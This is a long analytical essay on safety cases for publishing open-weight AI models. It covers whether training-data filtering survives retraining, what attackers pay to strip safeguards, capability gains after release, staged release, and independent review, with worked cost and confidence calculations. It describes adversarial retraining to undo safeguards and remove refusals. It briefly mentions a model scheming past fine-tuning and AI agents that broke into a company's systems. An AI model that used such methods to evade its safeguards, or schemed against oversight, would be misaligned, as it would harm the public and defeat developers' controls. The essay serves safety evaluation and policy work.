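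Suppose the attacker needs ten runs to find settings that work, and the text costs either nothing or $50,000. Also suppose that a run on a model 100 times as large costs 100 times as much. Leaving out labour, the totals are:

| Model | Ten runs | Total if the text is freely available | Total if the attacker must assemble it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion weights | $500 | $500 | $50,500 |
| 690 billion weights | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |

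A lone graduate with less than $1,000 could afford only the cheapest case, but a criminal group with $200,000 could afford all four and might share the result. The safeguard therefore has to cost more to undo than any such group could spend. If one could spend $1 million, even the most expensive case in the table would need to cost more than ten times what it does now.

Recovery might take more text in a larger model. If it took ten times as much, the cost of computing for the large model would rise to $500,000. The attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss could still afford that, with millions to spend. The cost of the text is a more promising barrier for the developer, because it doesn't fall as computers get cheaper. But it protects only subjects where good text is scarce, and most of the relevant data for protein models is already public.

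If an equally capable model without a filter is already available, attackers have no reason to restore what the filter removed. But the developer is then relying on the marginal-risk argument and shouldn't count the filter as a second, independent protection.

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering training data works best when a dangerous ability depends on precise facts found in a small, recognisable part of the data. Much of the biology that matters for weapons is like this. A model that has never read about a particular virus can't easily deduce the virus's behaviour from general chemistry.

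Filtering the training data works much less well on a model's attitudes and habits than on specialised knowledge. Removing toxic text doesn't reliably stop a model from producing it, and can make the model easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because being rude, or trying to comply with a harmful request, takes no specialised knowledge. For the same reason, filtering would probably do little against political manipulation, which mostly requires a model to write well.

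Much of the knowledge used in hacking is also what programmers need to write secure software. To find a weakness in a program, a model has to understand what the code does and how it can go wrong. A filter could remove guides to breaking into computers, but a model that is good at repairing faulty code would still have most of the skill needed for hacking. If the filter also removed explanations of common security errors, the model would be worse at avoiding them in its own code. Developers also train models on many programming tasks after pretraining, which could restore much of what the filter removed.

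Casper and colleagues list the overlap between offensive hacking and defensive security as an open question for filtering. Roland and colleagues warn that a clean separation may be impossible by any method when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one. Their cybersecurity module doesn't show whether offensive and defensive skills can be separated, because it learned from research papers on the subject while the main block learned from ordinary code. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting such papers, which is weak evidence about whether the model could break into a network.

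Filtering can fail in biology too. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's training data as an ineffective case, and think success may depend on how developers implement the filtering. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they checked the result, so outsiders can't tell what went wrong. The evidence so far also suggests that removing a whole field of science works better than removing a niche topic within it, but this takes away more knowledge that honest users might want.

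A developer might therefore use filtering for viruses and still need an inability or marginal-risk argument for cyberattacks.

### What a reviewer should ask for

A developer has to plan this evidence before training starts. Casper and colleagues warn that a bad filter may become apparent only at the end of a long training run, when the remedy could be to train the model again from scratch. Small trial models can catch some mistakes early. Before counting a safeguard in the weights, a reviewer should ask for:

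- A comparison with a model trained the same way but without the safeguard. If training a full-sized one is too expensive, the developer can compare smaller pairs at several sizes and show the trend. The largest model in the filtering and GRAM studies had 6.9 billion weights, less than 1% of Inkling's 975 billion, so the trend would have to hold a long way beyond the published evidence.
- The cost at which the ability comes back. A statement that the safeguard survived 10,000 steps doesn't tell the reviewer what happens at 20,000, and someone who can pay for the first 10,000 can usually pay for the rest. The testers should continue until the model recovers or they have spent the full budget of the strongest group likely to share it.
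- Attacks by a team that didn't build the safeguard and is free to choose its own methods. *TamperBench* ran 40 trials for each combination of model and attack, because an attack that fails with one setting may succeed with another. The team should also combine retraining with documents and search tools, which defeated every safeguard in *Deep Ignorance*.
- Scores on useful abilities before and after each attack. These show whether the safeguard damaged the model in general, and whether the attacked version is still good enough to help anyone.
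- Separate results for each pathway to harm, so that a large effect on one family of viruses can't hide the lack of an effect on another.
- An account of what the filter missed and who could get the data it removed. The developer should have experts search a sample of the approved text for dangerous material, and should test how much of the ability an attacker could recover using only public data.
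- Tests on practical tasks as well as multiple-choice questions. A model that can't recall facts about a virus may still be able to help someone who has the right papers find the mistake in an experiment.

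## Time after release: later improvements, staged access and society's defences

The evidence a developer has before release reflects the tools, prices and defences of that moment, but people may use the model for years. In that time, attackers will learn to get more out of it, other companies will publish stronger models and defenders will fix weaknesses, so the harm the model adds could rise or fall. The developer has to forecast these changes because it can't take the weights back if the forecast is wrong.

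### How much a published model can improve

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) collected published results on techniques that improve a model after its main training. They compared the techniques by compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the original model would have needed to match the improved one. A technique with a gain of 5 on a task helps as much as a fivefold increase in training compute.

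| Technique | Tested on | Gain | One-off cost, as a share of training | Cost of running the model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching the model to use a web browser | Factual questions | More than 13 | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting it to reason step by step | Many benchmarks | More than 9 | None | 10 times higher |
| Having a second model pick the best of 100 answers | Mathematics | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
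| Software that lets it plan, store notes and learn from mistakes | Programming | More than 10 | None | About 80 times higher |
| Training a small model on a stronger model's explanations | A range of tasks | About 10 | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. The one-off cost was usually under 1% of the original training cost, so far more people can afford to improve a model than to build one.

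These figures are old and probably too high. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and researchers who invent a technique tend to report the tasks where it does best. Estimates for step-by-step reasoning were much lower for a different set of models. Developers have since built that technique and tool use into many models, so an attacker can't get the same gains again by adding them. The gains also vary by task. Taking a model's most common answer was part of a combination with an estimated gain of more than 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks, but it did not improve gpt-oss's biology answers in OpenAI's tests.

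The last technique in the table matters most for old open-weight models, because stronger models whose answers could be used to train them will keep appearing. An attacker who had a stronger model without safeguards would use that one instead. But if the stronger model is hosted and refuses dangerous requests, the attacker could still collect its answers to harmless problems, such as debugging code or planning a long task, and train the old model on them.

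Cyberattackers may not need to retrain a model to make it more capable. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found that an attacker with a small, fixed computing budget could substantially raise an AI agent's score on capture-the-flag challenges. Repeatedly refining the prompt could work better than repeating the same attempt. A developer that reports only the chance of success over many identical attempts will therefore underestimate a persistent attacker. The gains were largest where a failed attempt leaves the target unchanged, as when an attacker studies a copy of a program on a private machine.

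Falling prices also weaken any argument based on cost. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Suppose undoing the effect of filtering a large model's training data takes $500,000 of computing, as in one of the earlier estimates. If that cost fell as quickly, it would be $50,000 after two years and $5,000 after four. Somebody may also publish a suitable collection of text for the retraining, which would remove the cost of assembling one.

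### Setting a margin for later gains

Davidson and colleagues recommend treating a test result as the least a model can do and adding a safety buffer, so that protective measures start at a capability level below the dangerous one. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least 10% of the time, and a threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks. They add that a developer may need a smaller buffer if it monitors how people use the model and can stop risky enhancements. A developer that publishes the weights mostly can't do that, so it needs a larger buffer.

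Compute-equivalent gains offer one way to decide how large. Suppose scores rise by s percentage points for every tenfold increase in training compute. The margin for a later gain of G is then

margin = s × log<sub>10</sub>(G)

On one mathematics benchmark that Davidson and colleagues used, 200 times more compute raised the score from 52% to 72%, so s is about 8.7 points per tenfold increase in compute. A technique equivalent to five times more compute would then add about 6 points, one equivalent to twenty times more would add about 11, and the two together would add about 17 if their gains multiplied in full. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining techniques brings diminishing returns, so 17 is probably too high.

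In an earlier example, apprentice hackers solved 40% of a set of tasks and the model solved 25 out of 100, so its true success rate could be as high as 35%. If each tenfold gain adds 8.7 percentage points (s = 8.7), the five points between 35% and 40% leave room for a later gain of less than fourfold, which is smaller than most of the gains in the survey. To leave room for a twentyfold gain, the model would have to solve no more than about 19 of the 100 tasks.

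To estimate s for a dangerous task, a developer would have to test models of several sizes on that task rather than reuse the value from mathematics, and even then scores may not rise as smoothly. The method also fails for tasks that no model can do without tools, because no amount of extra training would let a model without tools match one that can run code.

For those tasks, a developer could take a two-year-old open-weight model, rerun the tests from the time of its release with the best current tools and retraining methods, and see how far the scores have risen. If older models typically gained 15 points in two years, a new model 10 points below the threshold doesn't have enough margin. Past gains may be a poor guide if someone finds a much better technique, but they are still the right kind of evidence to extrapolate from.

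### Better defences and later release

Better defences could make it safe to publish a model that would be too dangerous to publish today. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) use "adaptation" for anything that reduces the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. They group adaptive measures by when the measures take effect. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive, defence stops an attack from doing its initial damage, and remedy limits the consequences.

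Their example of terrorists attacking critical infrastructure covers all three. Governments could cooperate to track and prosecute the attackers, operators could use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their systems, and hospitals could keep backup power.

In the formula for added harm, the main effect of avoidance is to reduce the number of attempts, that of defence is to reduce the chance of success, and that of remedy is to reduce the damage from each success. Suppose criminals make 200 attempts a year, each success costs $50 million, and a new model would raise the success rate from 1% to 2.5%. Releasing it would add $150 million of harm a year, exceeding a limit of $100 million. Suppose that two years later, better policing has cut the attempts to 180, better security has cut both success rates by a quarter, and better backups have cut the damage from each success to $40 million. Releasing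 the same model would then add $81 million a year and could pass.

Rivals' releases can also bring a withheld model's marginal risk below the limit for release. But those releases don't make anyone safer, so better defences are a sounder reason to reconsider the decision to withhold it.

The time available for this work is limited. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner points out that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly after the first model gets there. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She argues that trying to keep such a capability from spreading indefinitely would require ever more intrusive controls and still fail. She recommends instead using the gap between the most advanced models and those that anyone can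 get as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what is coming and can prepare.

Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability for a limited time, or by forecasting it earlier so that preparations start sooner. Forecasting may matter more in hacking, where recent open-weight models have trailed closed ones by only about four to seven months. A developer can't lengthen the buffer much by itself. If a rival is three months from publishing an equally capable model, holding back for two years gives defenders only three extra months.

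Even a long buffer is useless if nobody acts. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they work. They note that society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood its dangers. Toner warns that AI may advance too quickly for her approach to work, or that a new technique may suddenly make already public models much better at hacking. A safety case should therefore count only defences that are already working, or that somebody has the money, authority and a credible schedule to put in place.

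### Staged release

A developer can use the buffer by releasing the model in stages. Thinking Machines proposes starting with a small group and widening access only when the evidence supports it. Each stage gives the developer different information for the safety case, and each has blind spots:

| Stage | What the developer can learn | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders use the model through a hosted service | Which weaknesses it finds and how quickly owners can fix them | Whether organisations outside the group are fixing theirs |
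| Vetted defenders fine-tune it on the developer's servers | How much customisation adds, and whether it produces useful defensive tools | What attackers would train it to do |
| Vetted safety researchers examine and modify its internals | How easily safeguards come off, and how capable the model is without them | What a team with more time or money could achieve |
| The public uses a monitored service | How people try to misuse it | What people who avoid monitored services are planning |

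Publishing the weights is the last stage. Thinking Machines stresses that a model doesn't reach it automatically and may stay at an earlier stage until defences improve. The company compares early access for defenders to telling a software maker about a flaw privately before announcing it. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, called Project Glasswing, worked similarly.

Hosted fine-tuning is the least familiar of these stages. Thinking Machines argues that it gives users most of the benefits of open weights while the provider keeps control. To show what defenders can build by fine-tuning, it cites the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, who fine-tuned a model to find and repair software vulnerabilities. Thinking Machines runs a fine-tuning service, Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to favour this stage.

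The public stage provides weaker evidence than it may seem to. Suppose a million people use the monitored service for six months and the developer finds no serious attempt to plan an attack. The most dangerous users had good reason to stay away, especially if they knew the weights might be released later. The stage is more useful for learning which harms are common among ordinary users and whether the developer overlooked any.

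Thinking Machines hasn't yet specified the hardest parts of its proposal: what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how to treat uncertainty in that decision, which changes in capability or accessibility should halt progress, and how to measure whether society is ready. Without rules on these points, a developer under commercial pressure could call almost any result good enough. Thinking Machines plans to publish a more detailed framework.

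For cyberattacks, at least, a developer could measure how ready defenders are. Suppose defenders with early access use the model to find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. The software's makers fix 900 of them, and 80% of the affected machines install each fix. If each flaw on each machine counts as one opening, this closes 72% of the openings and leaves 28%. The developer could commit beforehand to keep the weights private until fewer than 10% remain, which would require, for example, fixes for 95% of the flaws and installation on 95% of the machines. This measure misses the flaws that defenders didn't find, so the developer should also check whether the model keeps finding new ones at the same rate.

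Stages can also last too long. Thinking Machines warns that they must move quickly enough for the lessons to remain relevant, since defenders learn little of use from a model when attackers already have more capable ones.

### Whether open weights favour defenders

The industry letter of July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many independent teams with access to open models will find and fix more vulnerabilities. It accepts that modified versions are hard to trace. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. OpenAI was among the later signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

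Anthropic didn't sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that broad access seems at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He wants testing before release to settle the question. Both sides have money at stake, because Anthropic sells access to closed models and many of the signatories build or sell products that use open ones.

The letter's argument is strongest for well-maintained software. A company can run a model on its own source code, fix the flaws it finds and send the repairs to millions of users within days. Attackers can then no longer use those flaws against them. But an attacker needs only one flaw that somebody hasn't fixed, and many organisations run old equipment that they rarely or never update. A repair can also help the attacker by showing where the flaw was, as with GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox.

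Whether a release helps attackers or defenders more depends on how quickly people install fixes and on who gets the model first. Defenders who have it six months early can close many security holes before attackers start looking, but if both sides get it on the same day, attackers can immediately target the systems that take longest to repair.

Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 is the best practical example on the letter's side. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the AI agents that had broken into its systems. The records contained real attack commands, and the filters on hosted models blocked them. Those models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual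 days. Using its own servers also kept the attackers' data, including stolen credentials, inside the company.

The incident is good evidence that defenders benefit from having a capable open-weight model, but weaker evidence for publishing a more dangerous one. GLM-5.2, which was already public and weaker than the best closed models, was good enough to investigate an attack by OpenAI's own models, including one more capable than any the company had released. Hugging Face, which signed the letter and whose business depends on open models, says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

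A hosted service with looser filters for vetted investigators could have prevented the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send sensitive data to another company. Small organisations might also struggle to get vetted during an attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises security teams to test hosted models on real malicious material before they need them, and to keep a local open-weight option.

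Amodei's case is stronger in biology. In his reply for Anthropic, he worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccine development, as an example of that best case. A model can help design a vaccine, but people still have to test and manufacture it and deliver it to millions of patients.

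Laboratory work slows attackers too, as the trial with novices showed. But an attacker has to succeed only once, and a released pathogen could spread before the defence is ready. The most promising defences are those that governments can put in place beforehand. Toner lists screening of DNA orders, disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment and treatments that work against many viruses, though she says she is no expert in biosecurity and offers the list only as a sketch. None of these requires the public to have the model's weights. Vaccine researchers could use a hosted version or receive the weights under strict conditions, so a developer that cites their work as a benefit of public release should count only what they would gain beyond such access.

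### Whether benefits belong in the safety case

A safety case should include a defensive benefit if the benefit reduces the same harm that the case limits. Suppose a model would add $150 million a year in damage from cyberattacks and help defenders prevent $80 million. The net addition is $70 million, below a limit of $100 million. But if the developer can show only that the prevented damage lies between $20 million and $140 million, the cautious figure is $20 million, and the net addition of $130 million is too high. The developer also mustn't count a defensive benefit twice, by assuming that better defences will lower the attackers' success rate and then subtracting the same improvement from the estimated damage.

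Other benefits of release, such as cheaper software, more competition and better tools for neglected languages, don't make an attack less likely or less harmful. If a developer could subtract their value from the expected harm, a sufficiently profitable model could pass no matter how dangerous it was. The people who benefit may also differ from those who are harmed. These benefits belong in a separate decision about whether to release a model that has already passed.

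A strict separation could block a model that would save many more lives through medical research than it would endanger. The better remedy is for whoever sets the limit on harm to consider such benefits when setting it, before seeing the results for a particular model. A regulator might, for example, accept a higher limit for models that hospitals can run privately. The developer would then have to meet that limit and couldn't argue for a new one after failing.

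## Checking the argument: standards of proof and independent review

Once somebody has set a limit on harm and the developer has argued that its model meets it, a reviewer has to decide whether to believe the argument. The developer's own staff are badly placed to do this, because they built the model and their employer wants to release it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes writing a safety case as motivated reasoning, because the writers want to demonstrate that the system is safe rather than find out whether it is. The paper compares them to a defence lawyer, who is right to argue one side as long as somebody competent argues the other.

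### How a reviewer attacks a safety case

The reviewer looks for defeaters, the specific reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason the conclusion might not follow even if the evidence is sound.

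Suppose a developer cites its model's poor results on a set of hacking tasks as evidence that the model can't help with serious cyberattacks. A reviewer could rebut the claim by using the model to carry out such an attack in a simulation. The reviewer could also undermine the evidence by showing that the testers' software kept crashing, or undercut the argument by pointing out that the tasks were nothing like the attacks criminals carry out.

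Barrett and colleagues propose three rounds of criticism, with revisions after each. The writers first criticise their own work, for example by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. They can also use a checklist of mistakes that are easy for them to miss. For instance, "uplift" may have a stricter meaning at the top of the argument than further down, or the testers may have picked a proxy task that is unusually hard for models. Experts from elsewhere in the company then review the case, followed by outsiders. As evidence that outsiders help, Barrett and colleagues cite a review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved credited the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

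Reviewers also need to record how they handled each doubt. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a record that gives the reason for raising a doubt, the assumptions behind it and how badly it could damage the argument. Recording the reason matters most when a reviewer dismisses a doubt, because without it nobody can check later whether the dismissal was justified.

### A worked review

Suppose a developer claims that publishing its model will add less than $100 million a year in expected harm for five years. It relies on inability for biology and on small marginal risk for cyberattacks. The best-funded group in its threat-actor profiles has $1 million. The reviewer examines five claims:

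| Claim | Developer's evidence | Reviewer's doubt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The listed pathways include every serious one | A workshop with experts | A biology company could retrain the model for its own work and publish the result | The developer tests such a version and finds it no more dangerous. The claim stands. |
| The developer's retrained version is about as capable as any the listed groups could build | One team spent $200,000 on retraining | Scores were still rising when the money ran out | An outside team spends $1 million and raises the biology score from 42% to 53%. The claim fails. |
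| Even the best modified version wouldn't help a novice make a virus | The model scored 42% and experts scored 55% | A model can do worse than experts and still help a novice | The gap is now two points, and the developer has no trial with novices. The claim fails. |
| The model adds little to the help hackers can already get | It solves as many tasks as the best downloadable model, at the same cost | The two models may solve different tasks, and the developer didn't retrain the older one | The models solve almost the same tasks, and the outside team's retraining doesn't change the hacking score. The claim stands. |
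| The conclusions will hold for five years | A forecast that defences will improve | The developer hasn't estimated how much attackers' tools will improve | The developer has no answer. The claim is unsupported. |

The reviewer dismisses one of the two doubts about hacking without asking for more tests. The reviewer explains that the developer weakened its own case by not retraining the older model, since retraining could only have raised the baseline.

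The developer can't publish the weights based on the hacking claim alone, because anyone who downloads them also gets the model's biological abilities. Barrett and colleagues use a method called Assurance 2.0, in which one unsupported claim leaves every claim above it unsupported, up to the top of the argument. This happens even if the reviewer can neither confirm nor rule out a doubt about the original claim.

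An unsupported claim may still be true, and nobody in the example has shown that the model would help a novice make a virus. The developer could test this by running a trial with novices or comparing the model's biological abilities with those of existing models. It would also need evidence about how much attackers' tools are likely to improve.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure that summarises such a review as the number of defeaters resolved out of the total, here three out of six. The count usefully records unfinished work, but it treats all doubts as equally serious. A case could score nine out of ten even if the remaining doubt is fatal, and a reviewer who raised only two easy doubts could report two out of two.

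### How doubt accumulates

Now suppose the developer repairs its case, and the reviewer becomes 95% sure of each of the five claims. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is

0.95<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.77

A reviewer who is nearly sure of every claim should therefore be only 77% sure of the whole argument. Barrett and colleagues ran a similar calculation on part of a safety case for a hosted model. That part covered whether the developer could detect a new kind of cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. Because it had seven components, 95% confidence in the whole part required about 99.3% confidence in each component. A full safety case has many more components.

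The remaining 23% is the chance that at least one claim is false, not the chance of a disaster, because the model might be harmless even then.

The figure of 77% also depends on the claims being independent. Confidence in the whole argument would be 75% if no two claims could be false at once, because the five doubts of 5% would add up to 25%. It would be 95% if the claims were always true or false together. A reviewer who doesn't know how the claims are related can conclude only that confidence lies between 75% and 95%. Barrett and colleagues use the lower figure as a cautious estimate. They write that it assumes independence, but it is a valid lower bound however the claims are related.

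In practice, claims often share a source of error. Suppose all five claims depend on tests by one team, and there is a 4% chance that its methods were bad enough to make all five false. Each claim also has a 1% chance of being false for some other reason. The reviewer is still about 95% sure of each claim, but the chance that all five are true is now 91%, compared with 77% if their errors were independent. However, a reviewer who discovers that the team's methods were bad can no longer rely on any of the claims. For backup arguments, where only one has to be right, shared errors lower confidence instead.

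Justifying the 95% in the first place is much harder. Barrett and colleagues prompted 50 copies of a small OpenAI model, each given a role such as economist or futurist, to estimate how likely eight published defeaters were to hold. The estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of them and 19% for the eighth, that a model schemes its way past fine-tuning. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but that shows only that the method is consistent, because copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes.

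*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any method of calculating confidence gives trustworthy results in practice. People who propose a method usually support it only with an example whose result looks plausible. Reviewers can still use the calculations to find the claims that most need work, or to see how small doubts about many assumptions can add up to serious doubt about the conclusion, but they shouldn't approve a release because the calculated confidence is high.

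### Whether tests can show that a model is safe

Much of a reviewer's confidence has to come from tests. In February 2026, David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe, and that no amount of investment was likely to change this in the foreseeable future (*Evidence*, 2026). He was talking about superintelligent systems, which would be much smarter than people at everything.

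His point also applies to present models, though less strongly. A better attempt might always succeed where a test failed, but nobody seriously doubts that a tiny model which can't write a working program is safe to publish with respect to hacking. Tests can support a claim of safety when the model falls far short of what an attacker needs, but they stop being convincing as that gap closes.

Anthropic described this happening in its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model. It concluded that the model hadn't reached the company's next threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but added that clearly ruling out that threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime". Its evidence included a trial in which the model still made critical errors that would have ruined a laboratory procedure. But Anthropic also wrote that it had a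 limited understanding of who the attackers were and which abilities would help them, partly because it couldn't access restricted information. More tests of the model wouldn't provide the missing information.

The same report shows how much a conclusion about a model can depend on the software around it. None of the 16 Anthropic employees surveyed thought Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher with the tools available then or soon after, although some thought it might with powerful enough tools. On one automated test, experimental software more than doubled the model's performance over the standard set-up. If a developer had published the weights of such a model, anyone could have built that software afterwards.

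Anthropic has continued to make these judgements, concluding in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating AI research and wasn't close to replacing the company's researchers. A developer can therefore reach a firm conclusion even after its standard tests stop being informative, but a reviewer then has to assess expert judgement, which is harder to check than a test score.

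A common reply is that no industry proves its products are perfectly safe. A clinical trial can miss a rare side effect, and a bridge that passes a load test may still collapse. Two other witnesses at the Canadian hearing, Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, wanted AI companies to satisfy an outside authority before selling a product, as drug companies do. Tegmark said that for medicines this means checking that the benefits outweigh the harms, which is a much less demanding standard than proving there are no harms. Some developers already argue that their models pose limited risk rather than none. Anthropic concluded in a separate report that the risk of Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through its own actions was "very low but not negligible".

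The reply is right that certainty is the wrong standard, but those industries can limit the remaining doubt in ways that open-weight developers can't. A regulator can withdraw a medicine when patients report side effects. Barrett and colleagues point out that car and aircraft engineers have standards for how much safety work a given level of risk requires, while developers of advanced AI have to decide for themselves. An open-weight developer can reasonably ask a reviewer to accept some doubt, but it has to say how much and justify that amount without assuming the model can be recalled.

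### When a standard amounts to a ban

Requiring a standard of proof that nobody can meet amounts to banning release. This objection is decisive against a rule that demands certainty. Barrett and colleagues think the required confidence should rise with the possible damage, and the objection is weaker against a rule of that kind.

Suppose a regulator will tolerate $10 million a year in expected damage from the chance that a safety case is wrong. To be cautious, it assumes that whenever the argument fails, the full damage follows. The required confidence is then

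1 − ($10 million ÷ yearly damage if the case is wrong)

| Yearly damage if the case is wrong | Confidence needed in the whole case | Confidence needed in each of five independent claims |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 90% | 97.9% |
| $1 billion | 99% | 99.8% |
| $10 billion | 99.9% | 99.98% |

The earlier case, with 77% overall confidence, would pass only if the damage from being wrong were below about $44 million a year. A developer of a modest model could probably meet the standard. Nobody could honestly claim 99.98% confidence in a prediction of what strangers will do with a very capable model over several years, so for such a model the rule would amount to a ban on publishing the weights. A ban is defensible if being wrong would cost $10 billion a year, but the regulator should admit that it is imposing one and not ask developers for evidence that can't exist. The developer could still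 offer the model as a hosted service, though that wouldn't help people who need their own copy.

The amount of review can also scale with capability. A model clearly weaker than those already available for download might need only a short comparison by an outside tester. One that matches them would need worst-case retraining, and one that exceeds them would also need trials with people and a second retraining team. Small developers would then not all have to pay for a full review, but the first comparison has to be reliable because it determines how much further review the model gets.

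A developer can also make its claim easier to prove by weakening it. Barrett and colleagues contrast a claim that a system poses no cyber risk with a claim that the chance of damage above a stated amount is below a stated percentage. It is easier to be confident in the second claim, but the reviewer must agree that those limits are acceptable. If the developer can't prove even the weaker claim, the reviewer should tell the developer what evidence would change the decision, such as a trial showing that novices gain less than a specified amount.

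### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can satisfy everyone who works on it and still be badly wrong. On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, reported in October 2009 that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish".

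Haddon-Cave found that a careful safety case would have identified the Nimrod's fire risk and prevented the accident. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the people involved treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flight. In a later speech, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales as *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he described a large amount of paper that declared the aircraft safe and missed obvious risks.

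The hazard behind the Nimrod XV230 fire was among those BAE Systems had listed but left "Open" (40% of the hazards) or "Unclassified" (30%), according to the summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. A record of unanswered doubts is therefore useless unless somebody has to act on it. For open weights, a serious defeater that remains open should block the release automatically, so that nobody has to find the courage to stop it at the last minute.

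Developers could easily repeat the "safe anyway" mistake by relying on the record of earlier open-weight models. Nobody has traced a catastrophe to one, but those models were less capable, so their record is weak evidence about a more capable model.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* summarises two of the engineer Nancy Leveson's objections to safety cases in general. One is confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports a conclusion and ignoring evidence against it. The other is that engineers try to justify a system after building it, when it is too late to change much. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias.

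Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, reject the idea that engineers write them only at the end of development, but consider confirmation bias a credible objection. Leveson also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this claim bold. Such a comparison is weak evidence against safety cases, because offshore drilling would be dangerous under any rules.

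Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted 80, according to a 2014 presentation by the UK Military Aviation Authority. One of the four it rejected was to rename safety cases "risk cases". A new name wouldn't have fixed the Nimrod's safety case, but the idea behind the proposal is sound. Writers should spend as much effort on why the system might be unsafe as on why it is safe. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) goes further, calling for countercases, which argue the opposite conclusion, and a systematic search for defeaters. A reviewer of an open-weight release could write a countercase setting out the most plausible way for someone to turn the model into a weapon, and ask the developer to refute it.

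Developers can also reduce bias by committing to their tests before they see the results. Zhang proposes that they specify in advance which attackers they are worried about, as medical researchers publish their analysis plan before running a trial. A developer that had named a group with a budget of $1 million, for example, couldn't later decide that testing the model with $200,000 of retraining was enough.

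### What reviewers need for open weights

The UK AI Security Institute's safeguards researchers rate full-access audits and careful selection of training data as the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models. They warn that no current technique offers a hard guarantee of safety. Full access means access to the weights and, ideally, to earlier versions saved during training. Anthropic found that different saved versions of Opus 4.6 scored highest in different risk areas, so its assessment used the highest score from any of them.

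Reviewers should also get a version of the model without refusals. They could remove the refusals themselves, but that takes time and may damage the model. Anthropic tests such versions of its own models, so providing one is practical. Reviewers should still try their own methods, in case the developer's version is weaker than one an attacker could make.

Retraining takes computing power. In the worked example, the outside team needed its $1 million budget to show how far the biology score would rise. A reviewer with $10,000 could have objected that scores were still rising, but couldn't have measured how much further they would go. Few universities or non-profits can spend $1 million on a single review. The developer could pay for the computers while the reviewers decide what to run on them. If the model might fail the review, those computers also have to be secure, because a leak would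 make the weights public before anyone had decided to release them.

Independent review requires more than hiring a separate company. QinetiQ was independent of BAE Systems on paper, but the Nimrod's safety case was still full of errors. Anthropic has an internal team that critiques its capability reports, which is useful, but the company's chief executive and another senior officer make the final decision. For open weights, the reviewers should choose their own tests, publish their conclusions without needing the developer's approval, and be paid regardless of what they conclude. Someone with no stake in the release should decide whether the reviewers' objections have been answered.

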